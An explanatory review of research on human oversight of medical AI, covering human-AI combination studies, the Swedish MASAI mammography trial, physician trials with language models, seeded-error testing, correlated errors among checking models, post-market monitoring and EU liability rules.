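*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known synthesis. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare such different tasks, it expresses each result in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*).

People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

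In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, an AI 73% and the two together 90%. In a test with the same design on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another possible explanation, based on the formula, is that a weaker AI leaves more errors to correct.

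In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most medical oversight. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same for generative AI. They used AI agents to search for studies and extract results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this analysis was exploratory. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some extraction errors may remain.

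Expecting a clinician with AI to outperform the better of the clinician alone and the AI alone is a demanding test. It is made slightly harder because researchers pick whichever scored higher, and that score may be partly luck. A hospital deciding whether to give its radiologists AI should mainly compare their results with and without it. Comparing radiologists who use AI with the AI alone tests whether their review improves the AI's results.

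### The Swedish mammography trial

The best clinical evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for workload and recalls.

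| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

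The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings and had a higher share of cancers found at screening, a statistically significant difference. Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening did not increase interval cancers by more than the preset margin of 20%, but it did not show that AI prevented them.

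With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may still help, since many were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm, and the trial's results so far don't show how many.

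The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but could switch on the software's marks on suspicious areas only at the end of the reading. They were instructed to recall any woman whose examination was among the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

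The trial supports the whole arrangement but doesn't isolate the effect of human oversight. The two groups differed in who got a second reader, whether radiologists saw scores and marks, and the recall rule. Any of these could have contributed to the additional cancers found. No group used AI alone, so we also cannot tell whether the radiologists improved on the software. They might have corrected many of its errors or dismissed some cancers it correctly flagged.

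The trial shows that more human checking is not always better. About nine in ten examinations had one reader instead of two, yet the programme found more cancers. However, the 16 radiologists were mostly very experienced, and all the images came from one manufacturer's machines, so a less specialised clinic might not get the same results.

An earlier Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower, did compare AI alone with radiologists. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that AI alone and AI with one radiologist each performed about as well as two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and an examination with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had selected it. This kept the AI's and radiologists' opinions independent, but people still reviewed the suspicious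 cases, so even "AI alone" was not fully autonomous.

The NHS has begun recruiting nearly 700,000 women for a much larger study of AI-assisted screening, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Physicians and language models

A 2026 trial of language models, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, did test the AI alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. The physicians used a version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, instructed to analyse each case independently and then set out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, and the other answered first.

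Physicians scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it gave a second opinion. The AI alone averaged 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%, which is close to the median). These scores, like those in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, measure diagnostic reasoning. The AI helped the physicians, but there is no evidence that they did better with it than it did alone. The trial was designed to detect differences of ten points between the two groups, so it could have missed smaller ones.

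The 75% came from the second group's answers before they saw the AI's analysis. After they saw it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of their improvement could have come from looking at the case again.

The physicians' diagnoses also seemed to influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that asks a language model for a second opinion should therefore probably not show it the physician's diagnoses.

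Everett and colleagues designed their system in response to a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring. In that trial, an unmodified language model did not significantly improve physicians' scores, and the model alone, with a median score of 92%, did significantly better than the physicians who used it. Everett and colleagues credit their workflow for the better result in their own trial. They may be right, but no group in their trial used an unmodified model, so differences between the two trials' participants or greater familiarity with chatbots could also explain the result.

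In both trials, the model working alone relied on facts that someone had already collected. A written case includes the relevant symptoms and test results, while a real patient may forget to mention a medicine or describe pain vaguely. The trials suggest that a physician may add little to the model's reasoning once the facts are written down, but they do not show that the model could have managed the consultation alone.

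### Giving some cases to the AI and others to the clinician

If review often fails to improve a good AI's answers, a hospital could stop asking people to review every answer. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues propose giving some cases to the AI alone and others to a radiologist alone. They base this on an experiment with 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays with and without the AI's estimated probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history.

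The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and made the radiologists less accurate when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history did help the radiologists, so they had useful information that the AI did not use.

When the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own opinion, they gave the prediction too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it and their opinion were based largely on the same image.

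Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance at 40%. The AI also gives 40%, based only on the same shadow, so the radiologist should stay at 40%. Treating the two opinions as independent and giving both full weight would raise the estimate to 80%. The radiologists in the experiment gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight, but that would still raise the estimate to just over 50%, perhaps enough to order an unnecessary test.

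Under the proposed policy, the AI reads every X-ray first. If its predicted probability falls in a range where it does better than radiologists, its answer is final. Otherwise, a radiologist reads the X-ray, usually without seeing the prediction. The cutoffs depend on the cost of a radiologist's time, which Agarwal and colleagues put at $10 per patient, and on the harm of a missed diagnosis.

In calculations for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung that can be a sign of pneumonia, the AI would decide almost every case alone if a missed case cost less than $100. If a missed case cost enough for accuracy to outweigh the radiologist's time, radiologists would be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's prediction. The AI would still decide the other 49% alone, because involving a radiologist would not make those decisions more accurate.

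This could also reduce the problem of rare errors. Radiologists would no longer spend most of the day on films that are almost certainly normal, and would find disease more often in the films they did read. But they might behave differently if they knew the AI had already removed the easy cases. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this, because they calculated the policy from the experiment's data without trying it in a clinic.

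The policy also covers only one finding at a time. A film may show no airspace opacity but still show a nodule or a broken rib. The software would have to be reliable for every finding that mattered before a hospital could let it close the film of the man with the cough. The experiment also judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialist radiologists, since most chest findings have no definitive test.

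Some medical AI already works without a clinician interpreting each result. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and recommends whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Its task is narrow, much as Utah's acne pilot limits the AI to a short list of treatments. Reading a chest X-ray involves checking for many conditions at once, so it is harder to automate safely.

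### Unfamiliar patients, drift and accountability

Dividing cases works only if the AI is reliable when it is confident, and it may not be when a patient differs from those in its training data. In the earlier example of a hospital in a mining region, the AI could be confident but wrong about a scarred lung, and under the policy no radiologist would look at the film.

Even software that performs well on past cases may need adjusting in a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past NHS mammograms. The AI found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, with slightly more false alarms. But when the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold because the images differed from the earlier ones. Before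 a hospital gives cases to AI, it should run a similar trial on its own patients.

Performance can also change after the launch, such as when the hospital buys a new scanner or installs an update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one mammography product on the same cancers. The older version, used in the Swedish trial, gave its highest score to 87.1% of cancers that screening had found, and the newer version to 93.5%. That is an improvement, but a cut-off chosen for one version may send different women to a second reader under the next. The hospital would have to recheck its cut-offs after every update and keep re-reading a sample of the films that the AI closes.

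The objection about accountability is harder to answer with data. If software clears an X-ray alone and misses a nodule, no clinician can explain the decision to the patient, because none looked at the image. Many patients would reasonably object to that, even if the software made fewer errors than a radiologist. But a radiologist's signature provides little accountability if they had ten seconds to check the software's label. A hospital that openly assigned some X-rays to software alone would at least have to name the person who set the cut-off, publish how often the software was wrong, and tell patients when nobody had read their X-ray.

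## Which designs help clinicians catch errors, and how can a manufacturer prove it?

A useful design makes radiologists more likely to reject a wrong label without making them equally likely to reject a correct one. In signal detection terms, it improves their ability to tell the two apart. Several popular designs instead seem mainly to shift the threshold for accepting the AI's advice, so that people accept more or less of it whether it is right or wrong.

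### Explanations of the output

Designers add explanations in the hope that clinicians will recognize a wrong answer when they see the bad reasoning behind it. If the software reports a chest X-ray as normal and a heat map shows that the shoulder influenced the result most, the radiologist has a reason to look again.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the classic test of this idea. In 2022 and early 2023, 457 US hospital clinicians judged what had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. Each saw two cases without AI and six with it, and the model was systematically biased in three of those six. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the model's predictions.

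Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations gave visible clues to the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

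Language models can now give written explanations, which should be easier to check than a coloured patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, while the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis as a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning.

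Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain answer. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the list's first choice 80.0% of the time, the step-by-step reasoning 30.4% and the plain answer 30.6%. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw the plain answer.

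Radiologists accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more often when they could read GPT-4's reasoning, and GPT-4 itself was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, against 75% when it gave a plain answer. These two differences probably explain most of the step-by-step format's advantage. The format kept an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the model's accuracy, but not in the subset of cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. The comparison of errors is also rough, because each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses.

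The reasoning averaged 189 words and the plain answer averaged 63. At an ordinary reading speed, the longer text takes about half a minute more per case. That is tolerable for a difficult scan but too long when a radiologist has one minute per film.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, saw the AI's answer and then saw its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

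### Confidence signals

A confidence signal shows clinicians which outputs to check more closely. It works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, and the difference can be small. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 language models on 200 written radiology questions and measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated its answer. Confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. A cut-off that caught most of the dangerous answers would also flag many correct ones.

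*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research in which cautious wording made people accept less advice without making their decisions more accurate. This would happen if people became more reluctant to accept any advice, rather than better at recognising bad advice. Even an accurate uncertainty signal can fail to help, because the cases that are hard for the AI may be equally hard for the person. However, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study in which diagnoses improved more with confidence scores than with AI advice alone.

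### The 2026 traffic-light trial

The best test of a warning signal against seeded errors is the second trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation on each. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

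The design had two cues. A general cue showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. A case-specific cue showed them the average of three language models' ratings of the recommendation, as a number and a traffic light. The control group saw only the recommendations.

According to the trial's registration, the light was to turn red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but under 100%, and green only at 100%. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the light would be red. The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which is from the same model family as the adviser.

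Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the drop that flawed advice caused in the first Qazi trial, though the two trials used different models and participants. The gain is worthwhile for cues that take a second or two to read, but the interval includes benefits too small to matter.

The score averages sound and flawed cases. If the whole gain came from the three flawed ones, physicians did about 15 points better on those, which would be impressive. But the same score could come from a smaller gain on the flawed cases and some improvement on the rest. It also doesn't show how many correct recommendations physicians rejected because the light was orange. The trial tested both cues together, so a hospital that wanted only the cheaper one, the general accuracy figure, could not tell from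 this result whether it works on its own.

Another reason to expect less in practice is that the researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations rather than using errors ChatGPT had made. Language models may detect a flaw added to a sensible answer fairly easily. But a model would presumably rate its own mistake as correct, and other models may do so too.

### When the checking models share the error

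How much a second model can catch depends on how far its errors overlap with the first one's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share of false claims that both accept is

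*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose the adviser is wrong 10% of the time and the checker 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases, and the checker flags 95% of the adviser's errors. If the checker errs only on cases the adviser also gets wrong, both are wrong in 5% of cases, and half of the adviser's errors go unflagged. With a correlation of 0.25, roughly what Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' answers, both are wrong in about 2.1% of cases, and about a fifth of the adviser's errors go unflagged.

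Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In the same experiments, pairs from different model families had less correlated errors than pairs from one family. But with one method they jointly accepted nearly as many false claims (8.9% against 9.8%), and with another they accepted slightly more. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Errors overlapped more among more accurate models.

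Models can also agree on wrong answers to medical questions. Wind and colleagues also tested panels of three models, and all three picked the same wrong answer on about 6% of questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small language model answer each medical exam question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and the model got 100 of those wrong. Eight samples from one model are a weaker check than three different models, but their agreement would give clinicians the same reassuring signal.

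That light could do harm, because people may take agreement as a sign that the AI is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that assessed the photos and the specifications separately. The experimenters set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments matched. Seeing that the assessments matched still made participants follow the advice more often, but seeing that they conflicted made no difference, even though a warning ought to help in those cases.

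Agreement between models is some evidence that a diagnosis is right. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), diagnoses on which GPT-4 and Claude 3 agreed were right 91.3% of the time in one dataset and 77.6% in another. A hospital could reasonably use disagreement to choose cases for a slow second look, but skipping that review whenever the models agree would be much riskier.

Developers can find some shared errors by challenging answers on which several models agree. Wang and colleagues gave their models documents that argued against a unanimous answer. The models changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones, so the test is informative, but it missed most of the wrong answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models each claim along with its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so developers can detect the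 error without knowing which claim is true. This test cannot expose the more dangerous case, in which a model consistently accepts the wrong claim and rejects its opposite.

A second chest X-ray product may well fail to detect the nodule behind the heart too, if both manufacturers trained on the same public collections of films and those collections contain few such nodules. A manufacturer that wants to sell a second model as a safeguard should therefore report how many of the first model's real misses the second one catches, because overall accuracy doesn't measure this.

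### Recording an opinion first

If the radiologist writes down a finding before the label appears, the label cannot influence the first look. The nearest clinical experiment is a trial by Everett and colleagues, in which some physicians answered before they saw the AI's analysis and others after. Their overall scores did not differ significantly. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Answering first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for answering second. That difference was not significant either, although it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the procedure.

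Recording an opinion first appears to have done poorly here, but the trial contained no seeded errors and the AI was better than the physicians. Under those conditions, anything that makes physicians stick to their own view will lower their scores. The design is meant to help when the AI is wrong, and that happened too rarely in the trial to show a benefit.

However, people who answer before seeing the AI's advice can end up rejecting good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence in the first answer cut the odds of adopting conflicting AI advice by about 42%. Participants knew the AI was right about 76% of the time, yet their final answers were right only half the time, so they must have rejected a lot of good advice. Campagner and colleagues found a similar pattern in clinicians who had recorded a diagnosis first.

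Recording an opinion before seeing the software's output therefore suits cases where the software's errors are dangerous and its users are good at the task without it. That describes a radiologist looking for nodules fairly well, but not a junior doctor trying to identify a rare blood disease.

### Forced pauses

A forced pause makes the clinician do something before accepting the output, such as wait ten seconds or tick the areas of the film they have examined. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which these measures reduced over-reliance, and Mishra and colleagues note that they also take more effort.

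No trial appears to have used seeded errors to test forced pauses on clinicians, so the size of any benefit in medicine is unknown. A ten-second pause on each of 120 films would add 20 minutes to a two-hour list. A radiologist may also spend the pause on the phone, and after a few weeks will probably tick the boxes without thinking.

A selective pause would be more practical. The software could prompt a second look only at films that scored close to its threshold, or that show something in an area where it often fails. If one film in ten triggered the pause, the delay would fall to two minutes. The pause would not help clinicians catch errors the software makes with high confidence.

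### Training

Hospitals turn most readily to training, but there is little evidence that it works. The physicians in the first Qazi trial had all taken a training course and still did markedly worse with flawed advice. Everyone in the second trial was also trained, which suggests that the traffic light adds some benefit beyond training.

The content of training probably matters more than the hours. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which people's acceptance of an AI's advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the confidence it stated. This suggests that a radiologist who accepts three wrong labels in a practice session, and then sees the nodules, will learn more than one who sits through a lecture on automation bias. That is a good argument for AESIA's "forced error" mode, but nobody seems to have measured whether such practice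 reduces clinicians' misses months later.

A training session in which a quarter of the labels are wrong could also teach participants to expect errors, and they may object to correct labels for the next week. Trainers should tell them afterwards how often the software is wrong in practice.

### Checklists or experiments?

A manufacturer could use any of these designs and still have overseers who miss most errors. Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check whether oversight meets the law's requirements.

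The cheaper way to assess oversight is with a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that the overseer knows about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) present a detailed version for hiring software, which they developed with a bank's software and compliance teams. It has guiding questions for each of Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. Questions like these help a company find gaps in its documents and its thinking.

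Langer and colleagues object to checklists mainly because an organisation can complete one without having effective oversight. They also doubt that anyone could finish writing one, because each requirement breaks down into endless smaller ones, such as limits on an overseer's working hours. If the items are vague, almost any arrangement will pass, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one available.

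The other way is to run an experiment. People who would really do the job oversee the system for a set time, while researchers record how many wrong outputs they detect and how accurately they override them. This measures what Article 14 is supposed to achieve. But it takes money and specialists in human behaviour, and the result may not transfer from one setting to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat it, for instance whether to do so after every update or change of staff. A small company could struggle to pay for even one study, and some questions may need several for a reliable answer.

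Langer and colleagues suggest following the checklist with an experiment if the checklist gives no clear result. This seems the wrong trigger for medical devices, because a checklist is most misleading when its result is clear. X-ray software with a good manual and a stop button would clearly pass, even if radiologists had only ten seconds per film to catch its errors. It would be better to decide by the harm a missed error could cause, so that software that can overlook a cancer needs an experiment even if it clearly passes the checklist.

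The objection about cost is also weaker in medicine than elsewhere, because medical device manufacturers already run usability tests and the draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias.

### A test for the X-ray software

The manufacturer of the X-ray software could run the following test before the sale.

The manufacturer recruits radiologists from the kinds of hospital that will use the product, including general radiologists, trainees who report films at night and doctors from small clinics. Chest specialists who helped develop the software don't take part. The radiologists read old films on the real screen, at the pace the instructions will allow, with the phone ringing now and then. Some read at the end of a shift.

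The wrong labels are errors the software made during development, when it called some films "normal" although a later scan confirmed a nodule. The manufacturer uses these errors in roughly the proportions in which they occur, so if half the misses are behind the heart, half the seeded errors are too. Swapping labels at random would put "normal" on films with obvious tumours, which any radiologist would catch. The list also includes films the software flags, some of them wrongly, to test for errors of commission.

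A second group reads the same films without the software. Some nodules are so faint that hardly anyone would find them, and without this group the manufacturer would blame the label for all of those misses. If radiologists overlook 30% of the nodules with the label and 28% without it, the label causes few of the misses. If they overlook only 10% without it, the label causes many of them, and the manufacturer needs to improve the screen.

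The manufacturer has to count both the wrong labels that radiologists miss and the correct ones they question. Suppose radiologists in a first version of the test catch 50% of the wrong labels and question 2.3% of the correct ones. The manufacturer adds a bright warning, and they now catch 75% but question 10%. By the formula for *d′*, their ability to tell wrong labels from correct ones is still about 2, and they are only objecting more readily. That might be worth having if an objection takes one minute, but the manufacturer should not describe it as better detection.

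The results should also include reading time. If the radiologists needed 70 seconds per film to reach the published figure, the instructions should include that time, because a hospital might allow only 15 seconds, and the manufacturer never tested the system at that speed.

A satisfaction survey can't replace any of this. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists found the formats about equally helpful, even though one led people to accept far more wrong diagnoses than the others.

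### How many seeded errors are enough?

If the radiologists see 60 wrong labels and catch every one, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that their miss rate is below about 5%, because a true miss rate of 5% would produce a perfect result only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). With only 15 wrong labels, one for each participant in the smallest usability test the FDA recommends, a perfect result would rule out only miss rates above about 18%.

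A perfect result is a lot to ask, even of good overseers. If the true miss rate is 2%, there is only a 30% chance that nobody misses any of the 60. A larger test can allow a few misses and still support the same claim:

| Misses allowed | Wrong labels in the test | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% |

In the clinical experiments, people missed far more than 5% of errors, so most manufacturers will be estimating a higher miss rate. If radiologists miss 18 of 60 errors, the rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 43%. A comparison of two groups with 60 wrong labels each has about an 80% chance of detecting that a new design cuts the miss rate from 50% to 25%, but would usually fail to detect a cut from 50% to 40%.

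All these figures assume that the 60 results are independent. They are not if six radiologists each read ten of the wrong labels, because one person's results tend to be similar: a careful radiologist, for example, tends to catch all ten. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's results. With a correlation of 0.3, the 60 results are worth about 16 independent ones, and a perfect score rules out only miss rates above about 17%. If each radiologist either always caught such errors or never did, the test would amount to six independent results, and a perfect score would rule out only miss rates above 39%.

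*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine AI models that judged the same items. The same formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, so the panel carried little more information than two independent judges would.

Showing the same few films to many radiologists causes a similar problem. If 60 people all catch the same nodule, the manufacturer learns a lot about that nodule but little about others. The strongest test uses about 60 radiologists and about 60 different wrong labels.

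The test should also keep errors rare, because people miss a larger share of what they seldom see, as Evans and colleagues found among breast radiologists. A miss rate below 5% in a test full of errors could be well above 5% in a hospital. Keeping errors rare makes the test much longer. At the software's real rate of five wrong labels per 1,000, encountering 60 of them means reading 12,000 films, which takes 200 hours at one minute each. If one label in ten were wrong, 600 films and ten hours would be enough.

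A large manufacturer can afford two hundred hours of reading. At $10 per film, the figure that Agarwal and colleagues used for a radiologist's time, the readings would cost $120,000, or $240,000 with a comparison group that works without the software. A small manufacturer could run most of its test at a high error rate and a smaller part at the real rate, to estimate how much worse people do when errors are rare. Either way, the number of wrong labels should vary between readers, and some readers should get none. Otherwise, radiologists will stop looking once they have found the number they expect.

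Even then, the participants know they are in a test and that no patient depends on them. The result is good evidence about the design, but it can't guarantee how clinicians will perform at night in a short-staffed department.

### What to monitor after the sale

The figure hospitals can collect most easily is the override rate, the share of outputs that radiologists change. It is hard to interpret alone, as two invented departments show. Each checks 1,000 outputs a month:

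| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs that radiologists override | 4 | 4 |
| Correct outputs that radiologists override | 6 | 6 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors left in the reports | 1 | 16 |

The dashboards would look the same in these two departments. Department A has good software and attentive radiologists. In department B, the software does badly, perhaps because of an old scanner, and the radiologists miss four out of five of its errors.

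A high override rate doesn't prove vigilance either. In the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They corrected roughly 39% of the AI's errors but also overturned 28% of its correct answers.

To tell the two departments apart, someone has to check the outputs that radiologists accepted. Suppose a second radiologist, who doesn't know what the first one wrote, re-reads 200 of the 990 accepted outputs in each department and catches every error in them. The chance of finding at least one error is about 20% in department A and 97% in department B. One month of re-reading provides more information than a year of override rates, but it takes a radiologist over three hours per department at one minute per film.

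Other signals are easier to collect. If the label stays hidden until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, the manufacturer can use the log to count how often radiologists switch from "nodule" to "normal" after seeing it. Those few films are obvious candidates for re-reading. Time stamps show which radiologists sign a report within four seconds. A fast signature doesn't prove inattention, since many normal films are easy, but the manufacturer can compare the speed with the pace in its own test. Later scans and cancer diagnoses reveal some of the misses, which the manufacturer can pool across hospitals.

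A change in the override rate is easier to interpret than the rate itself. If overrides fall by half after an update that fixed a known fault, the software has probably improved. If there was no update and reading times also fell, the radiologists have probably stopped looking as closely. A hospital can check by repeating the practice session with seeded errors, using old films.

The manufacturer's own test also goes out of date when an update changes which errors the software makes. A new version may find the nodules behind the heart that the old one missed, but start to miss ones near the collarbone. Radiologists who have learned where the old version fails would then look in the wrong place, and a test set seeded with the old version's mistakes would not reveal this. After such an update, the manufacturer needs to test a new group of radiologists on errors taken from the new version.

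## Who bears the blame when oversight fails?

The man with the missed nodule could sue the radiologist, the hospital, the manufacturer or all three. His claims against the radiologist and the hospital would probably rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. His claim against the manufacturer could also rest on product liability, under which a company pays for harm caused by a defective product even if the company was careful.

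### What the patient must prove against the radiologist and the hospital

Negligence law varies by country, but in most countries the patient has to show that the radiologist fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this harmed the patient. The software's label is unlikely to lower that standard, since the radiologist's job was to read the film. But careful radiologists also miss some nodules, so the miss alone does not prove negligence. An expert witness who already knows about the nodule will find it easily, which makes the radiologist look worse. A fairer test would be to mix the film into an ordinary list and count how many radiologists notice the nodule without knowing about the case.

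Harm can be harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose the nodule is cancer, and the nine-month delay cuts the chance of survival from 80% to 60%. Of 100 such patients, 40 die, including 20 who would have died without the delay. If this patient dies, the chance that the delay caused his death is therefore 50%. A court that requires the delay to be "more likely than not" the cause would reject his family's claim. Some courts instead compensate patients for the lost chance itself.

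A hospital usually has to answer for the negligence of the doctors it employs. It can also be negligent itself, for instance if it gave radiologists ten seconds per film when the instructions required a minute. The AI Act does not itself give patients a right to compensation, but a breach of the hospital's duties under it would be useful evidence. A claim based on the hospital's own negligence describes the failure better but is harder to bring, because the patient needs rotas, time stamps and software logs, whereas a claim against the radiologist can start with the film and the radiologist's signature.

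### The new EU rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) requires member countries to apply new liability rules from 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble treats AI providers as manufacturers, whether they install the software on a hospital's computers or run it in the cloud.

The definition of a manufacturer also covers anyone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital that writes its own X-ray software could therefore be liable without fault, even though the AI Act does not class that software as high-risk under the product route. The directive does not apply to a hospital that only buys and uses the software, or to the radiologist.

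The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that the EU corrected by one day in May. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software at all. An update that substantially changes old software can bring it under the new rules, because the law then treats the updated version as newly marketed.

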